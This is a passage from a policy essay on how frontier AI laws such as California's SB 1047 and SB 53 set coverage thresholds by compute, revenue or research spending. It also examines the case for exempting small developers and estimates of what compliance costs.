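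Some evidence suggests that harmful activity moves to exempt firms. Kaplow cites research by Becker and Henderson suggesting that American production shifted to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this contributed to worse air quality. In AI, the shift could happen by contract. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post about the California bill, warns that thresholds can favor large buyers who outsource the regulated activity to smaller, exempt firms. Brunel, the invented corporation with $40 billion of revenue, could pay the startup Alder to train a frontier model for it. If Brunel didn't control Alder, the rule that combines affiliates' revenue wouldn't apply, though a court might decide that Brunel had itself "initiated the training".

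Kaplow also shows that exemptions would do no damage if the government could tax exempt and regulated output at rates equal to the harm each causes. Firms would then choose correctly whether to be regulated. AI law has no such tax. The closest substitute is liability, which makes a developer pay after its model has caused damage, but this works only if the developer can pay.

### Firms that cannot pay for the damage

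Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. It is worth $10 million to society. A developer with $5 billion in assets would have to pay for the whole disaster, so the precaution is also worth $10 million to that developer, which has good reason to take it. A developer with $50 million in assets can lose only $50 million, so the precaution is worth $500,000 to that developer, which would save money by skipping it.

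Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay for the harm it might cause. Such firms are a standard reason for having safety rules instead of relying on lawsuits. A rule can work on a firm that could never pay for a disaster, because the expected fine only has to match the cost of complying. If a duty costs $2 million and the regulator catches half of all violations, a $4 million fine is enough to deter them, and a firm with $50 million can pay that. Kaplow points out that legislatures often exempt the firms to which this reasoning applies most strongly. California and New York, for example, exempt them from civil penalties.

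The best evidence that this affects behavior comes from the Texas oil industry. In 2001 Texas required drillers to buy insurance against damage greater than their own assets could cover, and insurers set premiums partly by safety record, according to the American Economic Association. Small firms therefore had to bear more of the cost of accidents. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that their environmental performance improved substantially and they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

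In *Too Small to Regulate*, Basu and Dixit (2017) examined how far a government should accept such a shift. In their example, 100 hamburger outlets can each double their profit by breaking a rule, and a firm that is caught loses all its profit. If every outlet is a separate firm, deterring them requires at least a 50 percent chance of inspection, which takes 50 inspectors. If one company owns all 100, one inspector is enough, because breaking the rule at a single outlet raises the company's total profit by only 1 percent but puts all of it at risk.

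More generally, if each firm has f outlets, an honest outlet earns π, and cheating adds g, then the share of outlets inspected must exceed g/(fπ + g). A government with six inspectors could control the 100 outlets if five firms owned 20 each, but not if ten firms owned ten each.

Having fewer firms means higher prices, and Basu and Dixit calculate the number that best balances prices against the cost of enforcement. The best number of firms, n, depends on an index equal to (n + ½)(n + 1)³, which rises with the value of the market and falls as inspectors become more expensive or cheating more profitable. For 1,000 outlets selling $3 burgers, where each inspector costs $100,000 and cheating saves 25 cents per burger, the index is 80,000 and the best number is 16 firms. If inspectors cost ten times as much, the best number falls to eight or nine. Monopoly is best only when the index is below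 12.

Their argument is about the best number of firms, and it doesn't directly support giving every firm the same duties. They concede that courts might think it excessive to take all of a large company's profit for a violation at one outlet. The saving in inspectors is also likely to be smaller in AI, where a developer has a few models instead of hundreds of branches. But the amount a small firm can lose is limited in any industry.

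In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI companies could pay for a $20 billion disaster, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft almost certainly could, while many startups plausibly could not. Trout works for an AI insurance company and previously treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem. He now thinks other pressures matter at least as much, including the race for market share and overconfident founders. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. If he is right, limited liability is a good reason not to exempt small developers, but being able to pay doesn't ensure that large ones will take enough care.

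### SB 1047 and its veto

In 2024, California came close to adopting the same duties for every frontier developer. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill had no revenue test, so a startup with a covered model would have had the same duties as Google.

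Those duties were much heavier than the ones California later adopted. Before training a model, a developer needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut it down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or comparably serious harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

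The bill capped the penalty for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety at 10 percent of the model's training compute cost, and at 30 percent for later violations. For a model with $100 million in training compute, the caps would be $10 million and $30 million. If affiliated companies had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying, a court could set aside limited liability and hold all of them responsible.

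Governor Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

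Newsom's veto message is about the size of models, not of companies. Michigan Public (2024) reported him as saying that "smaller upstarts" could be just as disruptive, but a large company can also build a small, specialized model. He did not propose strict duties for everyone who builds such a model, and he worried about holding back innovation. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the same compute threshold and did not address the small, specialized models he had warned about.

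### Equal duties for comparable models

Newsom's objection leads toward a capability trigger, which would apply a law to any model that can do specified dangerous things. An early version of SB 1047 included a similar test for models covered by its compute threshold. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably rule out that its model had, or might come close to having, a "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to make certain catastrophic harms significantly easier to cause.

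In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and update a capability-based definition of frontier AI. She points out that developers can derive a small model from a large one and keep much of its ability, so a compute threshold may treat two equally capable models differently. But she wants the law to cover relatively few models, because she sees unnecessary coverage as a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

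*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is similarly limited. It would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, whatever their revenue. The regulator would switch to a capability-based definition once it had a workable one. ARI says it intends to cover only a handful of well-resourced developers.

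These proposals would treat developers of comparably capable models alike and exempt most AI companies. Some scholars reject even this limited form of equal treatment. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses.

The revenue test in the state laws is hard to defend if the aim is to treat comparable models alike. The best example is Musk's company xAI, which according to Maldonado was the first developer to cross 10^26 FLOP, with Grok 3 in February 2025. Trout reports that xAI's revenue two months earlier was running at about $100 million a year, a fifth of the threshold in SB 53. By March its investors valued it at $80 billion. If SB 53 had been in force then, revenue from Musk's other companies might have counted toward the threshold, but an independent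 laboratory with the same model, revenue and backing would have had no duty to write a safety framework.

The law firm WSGR notes that SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to frontier developers regardless of revenue. An employee of a lower-revenue developer could therefore report a danger that the law never required the company to look for.

*More on SB 53* says that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". Its author thinks the risks are small and the law's costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size, and accepts that there are practical reasons to spare new competitors. Still, someone who thinks the risk is real has little reason to exempt a company that can afford the training run but whose sales are still low.

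### The cost of finding out what a model can do

The main objection to capability triggers is that developers have to test a model to learn whether the law covers it, and testing is itself a fixed compliance cost. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after the veto, argues that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be "a death knell for many startups". Such testing would mean thousands of evaluations of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

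Under Transformer's alternative, the law would use a compute threshold to choose which models to test, and would restrict only those the tests showed to be dangerous. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes a similar design, noting that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk.

An invented example shows how much the filter can save. Suppose 1,000 developers have one model each, and ten of the models are dangerous. A test costs $200,000, the full safety duties cost $2 million, and applying those duties to a dangerous model prevents $20 million of expected harm. Fifty of the models are above the compute threshold, including eight of the dangerous ones. Twenty of those 50 models, including three of the eight dangerous ones, belong to developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

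| Policy | Cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties for all 1,000 developers | $2 billion | $200 million | −$1.8 billion |
| Test all 1,000 models, full duties for the dangerous ones | $220 million | $200 million | −$20 million |
| Test the 50 above the compute threshold, full duties for the dangerous ones | $26 million | $160 million | $134 million |
| The same, but exempt the 20 developers with low revenue | $16 million | $100 million | $84 million |

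The filter misses two dangerous models but is still far better than testing every model. Testing every model would be better only if a test cost less than about $38,000. The objection is therefore a good argument against testing every model, but it doesn't justify a revenue exemption, which in this example saves $10 million and gives up $60 million of protection. The exemption would be worthwhile only if none of the 20 low-revenue developers had a dangerous model.

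A developer above the compute threshold can also usually afford the test, which at $200,000 would add 0.2 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run. Some developers will have tested their models anyway, so their extra cost is mostly that of reporting the results. Bommasani and colleagues observe that companies already produce much of the information a transparency law would require, which makes it considerably cheaper to share. A small laboratory that has never tested for biological or cyber risks would have to pay for the tests as well.

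Transformer mentions that some versions of SB 1047 extended the duties to models below the threshold if their capabilities were similar to those of models above it. The article calls this "a bit of a fudge", since a developer still has to find out how capable its model is. A legislature could let developers run cheap general benchmarks first and require the expensive tests only for models that score close to the frontier. That would spare most startups the expensive tests, but it could miss a specialized model that is poor at most tasks and very good at designing a pathogen.

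A capability trigger also comes too late for some precautions, because nobody can test a model before it is trained. SB 1047, for example, required protection against theft before training began. If that duty depended on test results, the model would be unprotected during training. Duties of this kind therefore need a trigger that the developer can measure in advance, such as planned compute or spending.

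## Compute, revenue or research spending as the trigger

The main reason to use training compute as the trigger is that a developer can estimate it before a training run starts, but can't know then how much the finished model will earn. Some venture investors would rather use revenue, and some legal scholars prefer research spending. Compute is a proxy for what a model can do, revenue for what a company can afford, and research spending for how close a company is to the frontier.

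### Training compute

The fullest defense of compute thresholds is *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*. It starts from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall smoothly as developers add training compute, data and parameters. Practical abilities improve too, but sometimes in jumps. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could hardly add or subtract until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities can appear in the same way, it makes sense to look for them first in the models trained with the most compute.

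Compute is also practical because a regulator can check a developer's estimate after training, and the cost of large runs keeps most small developers below the threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies than direct measures of capability. Like Transformer, the law journal article recommends compute only as a filter. With a filter, missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than testing a harmless one, and most objections to compute thresholds are about missed models.

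Estimates of training compute usually cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding it for good answers. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, pretraining took roughly 99 percent of training compute when lawmakers first proposed these thresholds. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that the later stages took 10 to 20 percent, and many expected that share to grow.

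A law can also count compute used after pretraining, and the American texts do count fine-tuning. But a computing operation in these later stages may add far more capability than one in pretraining. The law journal article reports that many techniques applied after pretraining improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26 and remain well below the American threshold.

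Inference, the computation a trained model uses to answer a query, is harder to deal with. A model can work through a problem in more steps, or try it many times and keep the best answer. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may require only 10^24 in one that uses much more inference. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, though Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, thinks its training probably took less than 10^25 FLOP. The resources for running models this way are also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

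*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes to measure both kinds of compute together, by a weighted sum of their logarithms:

score = a log(training compute) + b log(inference compute)

If the weights a and b are equal, using 100 times as much inference makes up for 100 times less training, as in Ansari's example. But users can often choose how much inference a model spends on a query, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Adding up all customers' queries would avoid this, but the total would measure a model's popularity more than its capability and would be unknown until after release. A law can require developers to test covered models with large amounts of inference, but this requirement doesn't apply to models that were never above the training threshold.

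The European Commission can partly remedy this by designating models below 10^25 FLOP. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) still expects the threshold to matter more than the Act's word "presumption" suggests, because the EU AI Office has few resources and needs a clear cutoff. A general compute threshold can also miss specialized biology models, which can be risky with very little compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, therefore set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold.

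Developers and regulators also have to agree on which compute to count. Suppose a run should take 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but it fails when 60 percent complete and the developer restarts it from a copy saved at 40 percent. Repeating a fifth of the run adds 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 1.08 × 10^26. The model is above the American threshold only if the law counts the repeated work. Synthetic data, meaning training data that another model generated, raises the same question. The European Act counts the compute used to produce it, but there is no agreed general standard. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with similar thresholds may answer such questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not another.

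A short regulation could settle how to treat restarts and synthetic data, and neither matters for a model far above the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's other examples are harder. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute used to run it might count as training. And if a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, its developer could use it to train an equally capable successor below the threshold.

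### How a fixed threshold drifts

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that might have been. Only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26. Many developers disclose too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders often can't tell whether a model exceeds a threshold, though a regulator can demand the developer's records.

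The projections that Crowell & Moring cited match those in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Its median forecast for models above 10^26 FLOP is 10 by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment stalls, and 528 if investors spend heavily and many companies train large models. Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP would delay the increase only briefly, since the median forecast has more than 100 models above that level by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

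These are counts of models, and one developer may have several, so the number of covered developers should grow more slowly. But Epoch AI counts only notable models and leaves out later versions built on the same pretraining run. As the frontier advances, more of the models just above a fixed threshold will be too obscure for its list.

A compute threshold would have to rise very fast to keep the number of developers above it constant. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If every developer's largest run grew at that rate, the threshold would also have to rise fivefold a year, doubling about every five months, to cover only the same developers. Starting from 10^26 FLOP at the beginning of 2026, it would reach 5 × 10^26 a year later and about 6 × 10^28 by the beginning of 2030. The FRONTIER Act would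 allow two years between reviews, in which time an unchanged threshold would fall behind by a factor of 25.

Growth in training compute may slow. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, a fivefold yearly increase in compute would fall to about 2.9-fold (5^(2/3)), unless developers add chips faster.

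Instead of keeping the number of developers constant, a legislature might want the threshold to represent the same cost, so that it never reaches companies with small budgets. The threshold would then have to rise at the same rate as chip performance per dollar, which has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. If the legislature wanted the threshold to represent the same capability, the threshold would have to fall, because better algorithms let developers get the same results with less compute. Estimates of this improvement range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, and the table assumes threefold.

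| What stays constant | Yearly change in the threshold | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of developers covered | × 5 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 6.3 × 10^28 |
| Cost of reaching the threshold | × 1.49 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.9 × 10^26 |
| Capability at the threshold | ÷ 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

After four years, the highest figure is about 50,000 times the lowest. Ball's 2024 newsletter post *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional, describes the resulting dilemma. If the threshold follows the frontier, the law covers only the largest companies, although smaller ones soon reach the same capability with less compute. If the threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP, the law eventually covers much of the industry. Ball also points out that companies try to reduce their compute use even without regulation,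 because compute is a cost, whereas they usually want to grow.

A threshold that rises with the frontier suits a law meant to discover new dangers, since they will probably appear in frontier models first. It works poorly for a danger that testers have already found, because each increase exempts more models with the dangerous ability. Transformer suggests raising the threshold when testers find nothing dangerous in a generation of models. This ties increases to evidence, so the threshold should stop rising once testers do find a danger.

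A threshold could also adjust automatically. Epoch AI's study of training time treats a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by compute when its developer published it. As a legal test, this would keep the number of covered models stable, but to tell whether the law applied, a developer would have to guess how much compute its rivals were using.

### Revenue

Appenzeller and Perault prefer revenue as the trigger because a company earns a lot only after it has built a product and found customers, and by then it can pay for lawyers and audits.

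Revenue is also easier to assign to a company than training cost. Appenzeller and Perault cite a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training Meta's open-weight Llama on the outputs of a DeepSeek model. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000, but adding all the related research by both companies would bring the total closer to $1 billion. A law that covered models costing over $100 million would have to specify which figure to use, and a startup building on other companies' models might not know what those companies had spent.

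But revenue can understate a company's ability to pay. The invented startup Alder had $12 million of revenue over three years and spent $1.2 billion of its investors' money. A $2 million safety framework would be 17 percent of that revenue but less than 0.2 percent of that spending. Revenue can also overstate ability to pay. Appenzeller and Perault accept that a company with substantial sales may have little to spare because training is so expensive, and they criticize a Colorado proposal with a threshold of only $5 million.

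A more serious problem is that a model can be dangerous before it earns anything. California's test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so if a company releases its first successful model in January 2027 and earns $3 billion that year, it doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028. A laboratory that uses its best model only for its own research may have no sales. Transformer's objection to counting a model's users also applies to revenue, because both numbers are known only after deployment, which may be too late.

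A revenue threshold alone would also cover a supermarket chain that trains a small model to predict demand for milk, so the state laws apply it only to developers already above the compute threshold. Revenue is a better trigger for duties whose benefits grow with the number of customers than for duties meant to prevent a catastrophe that a single customer could cause.

### Research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a spending trigger that would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or that plans to spend that much in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the law could apply before training begins. They present the $1 billion figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

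Supporters of regulating companies rather than individual models argue that many risks don't come from a single model. A foreign government could steal a valuable training method from a company with weak security, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer could run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. It could also combine a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weaker model that has it.

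Regulating the company also avoids the question of when an updated model becomes a new one. A developer could report regularly on everything it is training or running. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with regulating banks, whose products change constantly and can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a drug doesn't usually change after approval.

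Much of this argument is about what the duties should cover, and a law can impose company-wide duties without a spending trigger, as California's does for risks from internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this option a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some drawbacks of measuring compute.

They also expect a spending threshold to need much less frequent updating than one based on the properties of models. This is not entirely convincing, because spending at the frontier has grown so fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 its spending was close to $40 billion a year. Some of that presumably pays for serving customers, but Epoch AI also finds that frontier training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a $1 billion threshold would become outdated almost as quickly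 as a compute threshold.

A clear advantage of a spending threshold is that cheaper chips don't push anyone over it. At current rates of improvement, a laboratory whose budget buys 5 × 10^25 FLOP today will be able to buy 10^26 in less than two years with the same budget, but it would stay exempt under a spending threshold. The number of covered companies would grow only as more of them spent $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies produce frontier systems.

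A threshold based on research spending can miss a company that copies a competitor's methods. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90 percent of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run, in experiments, data preparation and failed attempts. On that estimate, a company that spends $1 billion on research may spend only $100 million on final runs. A competitor that could copy its methods would avoid much of the other $900 million, and might train a similar model without coming near the threshold. The threshold can also cover a company that spends $1 billion on research and produces nothing dangerous.

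Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread so widely that models far behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They would still want special rules for the leading companies, but for everyone else, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". They mention restricting the use or possession of powerful models, but they worry about personal liberty and doubt that such restrictions would work without international coordination. They are more confident about investing in defenses for critical infrastructure.

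### Combined triggers

A law can cover developers that meet both of two tests or developers that meet either one. Suppose each test misses 20 percent of dangerous developers and wrongly covers 10 percent of harmless ones, and the errors are independent. A law that requires both tests to be met would miss 36 percent of dangerous developers and cover 1 percent of harmless ones. A law that requires only one would miss 4 percent and cover 19 percent. Companies with more money tend to train larger models, so real errors overlap and the differences would be smaller. Brundage and colleagues note that people disagree about which kind of error they would rather tolerate.

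The table applies three combinations of thresholds to the invented developers Alder, Brunel and Corvid and to two new ones. The thresholds are 10^26 FLOP, $500 million of yearly revenue and $1 billion of AI spending over three years. Dunmore is a leading AI company with large sales. Elmet is a research institute that uses cheap chips in 2030 to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, on a total budget of $60 million.

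| Developer | Tests it meets | Compute and revenue | Compute or revenue | Compute, and either revenue or spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Compute, spending | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Brunel | Revenue, spending | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Corvid | None | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Dunmore | All three | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Elmet | Compute | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |

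The states use "compute and revenue" for their upper tier, and that rule covers only Dunmore. "Compute or revenue" adds Alder, but also Brunel, whose only model is small, and Elmet, which could least afford an audit. The mixed rule covers Dunmore and Alder, the two developers that have both a large model and the money to examine it. No combination covers Corvid, which fine-tuned another company's model, at least if the law doesn't count the original developer's compute as Corvid's.

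Requiring a model to meet a cost threshold as well as a compute threshold can also slow the compute threshold's drift. SB 1047 required a covered model to have used more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of compute. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million today, the same money will buy 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP in four years at the current rate of improvement, so the effective threshold would rise to that level without any amendment.

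If a law applies only to developers that meet every test, it doesn't take effect for a developer until the last test is met. Adding a revenue test to a compute test therefore loses the advance warning that compute provides. A legislature could avoid this by using planned compute or spending to trigger the precautions needed before training, and revenue to trigger only later duties such as a yearly audit.

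## How large compliance costs are and how far they are fixed

The case for exempting small developers depends on the fixed cost of compliance being large relative to a developer's revenue or spending. If a startup can comply for the price of a few salaries, the exemption does little to protect it. Frontier AI laws are too new for experience to show how large the costs are, so the evidence comes from a large study of American firms in general and from forecasts about AI, some of them rough.

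### Compliance work in American firms

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated compliance costs from data on the workers who do compliance work, rather than by asking businesses. They scored 19,636 job tasks from O*NET, a database of what workers in each occupation do, by how far each task concerned regulation. They combined these into a score for each occupation, then applied the occupation scores to wage data from about 1.2 million American workplaces for 2002 to 2014.

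Suppose a firm with a wage bill of $2 million pays a compliance officer $80,000 for work that is entirely about regulation, and a personnel manager $120,000 for work that is one-tenth about regulation. Its compliance labor costs $80,000 + $12,000 = $92,000, or 4.6 percent of wages. For the average real firm, the figure was between 1.34 and 3.33 percent, depending on how broadly compliance was defined. The higher figure includes tax. Adding equipment raised the cost by about a fifth. The measure also tracked known changes in regulation, rising among credit card issuers after Congress restricted their fees in 2009 and falling in oil and gas after the deregulation of 2005.

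Compliance costs as a share of wages rise until a firm has about 500 employees and then fall. If these costs were purely fixed, the share would fall steadily as firms grew. In the version of their paper published in *The Review of Financial Studies*, Trebbi and Zhang put the share at mid-sized firms 47 percent above that of the smallest firms and 18 percent above that of the largest. If the smallest firms spent 1 percent of wages on compliance, mid-sized firms would spend about 1.47 percent and the largest about 1.25 percent.

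The authors attribute the rise mainly to exemptions, which a firm loses as it grows. Above about 500 employees, a firm can hand compliance to specialists who serve the whole company, and the share falls. The authors found no evidence that inspectors' treatment of small firms plays a part.

The low share at small firms therefore doesn't show that they could comply cheaply with a uniform rule, because many of them are exempt from the rules that cost the most. The decline from mid-sized to the largest firms is better evidence of how far costs are fixed. If compliance costs were entirely fixed, their share of wages would be seven-eighths lower at a firm with 4,000 employees than at one with 500. The share at the largest firms is only about 15 percent lower than at mid-sized ones. Most compliance work in the American economy therefore seems to grow with the firm, though the largest firms also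 face some rules that mid-sized ones don't.

This is only a rough guide for AI. Trebbi and colleagues did not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, which matters most to a new entrant. They also excluded work done by outside lawyers and consultants. In surveys, outside advisers account for 3 percent of compliance costs in finance and 9 percent in manufacturing, but a ten-person company with no in-house lawyer probably relies on them more. Wages are also an odd benchmark for a frontier developer, which may spend far more on chips than on staff.

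### Where the 17 percent figure came from

The most quoted estimate is that the European AI Act adds 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. It comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission. They assumed that an average AI system cost €170,000 to develop, and listed the work needed to meet five requirements, on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. They estimated that this work would take about 343 hours and cost €10,977 at €32 an hour. Security tests, data and extra staff added €18,300, bringing the total to €29,277 a year, or 17.2 percent of the development cost.

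Later that year, Mueller estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), a paper for the Center for Data Innovation, that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had probably applied the 17 percent to all AI investment. The arithmetic supports this. The original study's higher forecast of European AI investment for 2021 to 2025 totals €182 billion, and 17.2 percent of that is €31 billion.

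CEPS objected that the main duties applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be a tenth of the total. It also objected that 17 percent was the cost to a company that did not already meet any of the requirements, whereas most companies test their products for accuracy without a law requiring it. Renda and colleagues expected existing practice and learning to reduce the cost by about 36 percent by 2025, which would bring 17 percent down to 11. With both corrections, their own estimates for Europe over the same five years total about €4.4 billion, including certification costs.

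The 17 percent figure is still cited after the correction. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports an overhead of "as much as 17%" on the development costs of affected projects, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) reports up to 17 percent of a system's total expense. Both call it an upper estimate, but it was calculated for one hypothetical system at one price, so it does not work like a tax rate. If the same 343 hours and security tests were enough for a system costing €1.7 million, the share would be 1.7 percent. The figure also has almost no bearing on frontier models, which fall under the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models.

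Some high-risk systems need a quality management system, a documented set of procedures that an outside body audits. Using an expert's figures for medical devices, Renda and colleagues split the cost into a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of employees. At the low end of their range, a firm pays €167,100 plus €973 per employee in the first year.

| Employees | First-year cost (low estimate) | Cost per employee |
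|---|---|---|
| 10 | €176,830 | €17,683 |
| 50 | €215,750 | €4,315 |
| 100 | €264,400 | €2,644 |

About 60 percent of the compliance cost for a firm of 100 people is fixed, but that figure is largely an assumption, because the study split most set-up and audit costs evenly between fixed and variable. The amounts may also be too low. Most experts at the study's workshop thought its wage rate of €32 an hour was less than AI specialists earn, and the study excluded outside legal advice. Germany's Federal Statistical Office later estimated that bringing a high-risk system into compliance costs about $600,000, plus $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*.

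### Estimates for general-purpose models

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for large general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It covers a European Parliament draft that The Future Society, an advocate of stricter rules, considered the most demanding version then under negotiation. The analysis assumes that a developer would add five staff for three months to test a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and that each tenfold increase in compute would lengthen this testing by a third. The estimated cost of outside testing also rises with compute, but more slowly than compute does, and the cost of documentation is the same for every model.

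| Training compute | Internal testing | Outside testing | Documentation and quality system | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

On these assumptions, a hundredfold increase in compute raises compliance costs by 72 percent, while the investment grows 33-fold. The cost per model is therefore nearly fixed, and its share of the investment falls almost as fast as the investment grows.

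These percentages understate the burden on some developers, though. The Future Society compared the cost of compliance with the price of buying all the chips and other hardware, rather than renting them for one training run. For a developer that rents hardware for a 10^26 FLOP run at €100 million, the same €1.41 million is 1.4 percent of the rental price. The estimate also assumes that the developer already employs a team to attack its own models and look for weaknesses, so a laboratory without one would face the additional cost of building it.

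Official estimates are harder to find. The European code of practice, which sets out how developers can meet the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, gives no figure and says only that the work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower provisions.

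The nearest American equivalent concerns a reporting rule, proposed by the Commerce Department under President Biden, that would have required developers of very large models to report to the government every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if all 15 had to report. Industry groups said this was far too low. The chief executive of one payments company estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart also cites a Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, which found large errors in both directions.

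Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read New York's RAISE bill and estimate the hours needed to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Even at $500 an hour, 2,810 hours comes to $1.4 million. These estimates are closer to educated guesses than measurements, because the models had no records of actual compliance with this law to draw on. The estimates also cover the June 2025 bill, which required yearly outside audits that the amended law doesn't.

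Most forecasts of compliance costs for frontier developers fall between about $100,000 and $1–2 million a year. I would allow for several million under a law with serious audits and security requirements, because estimates based on paperwork hours tend to leave out the cost of both.

### Which duties are fixed

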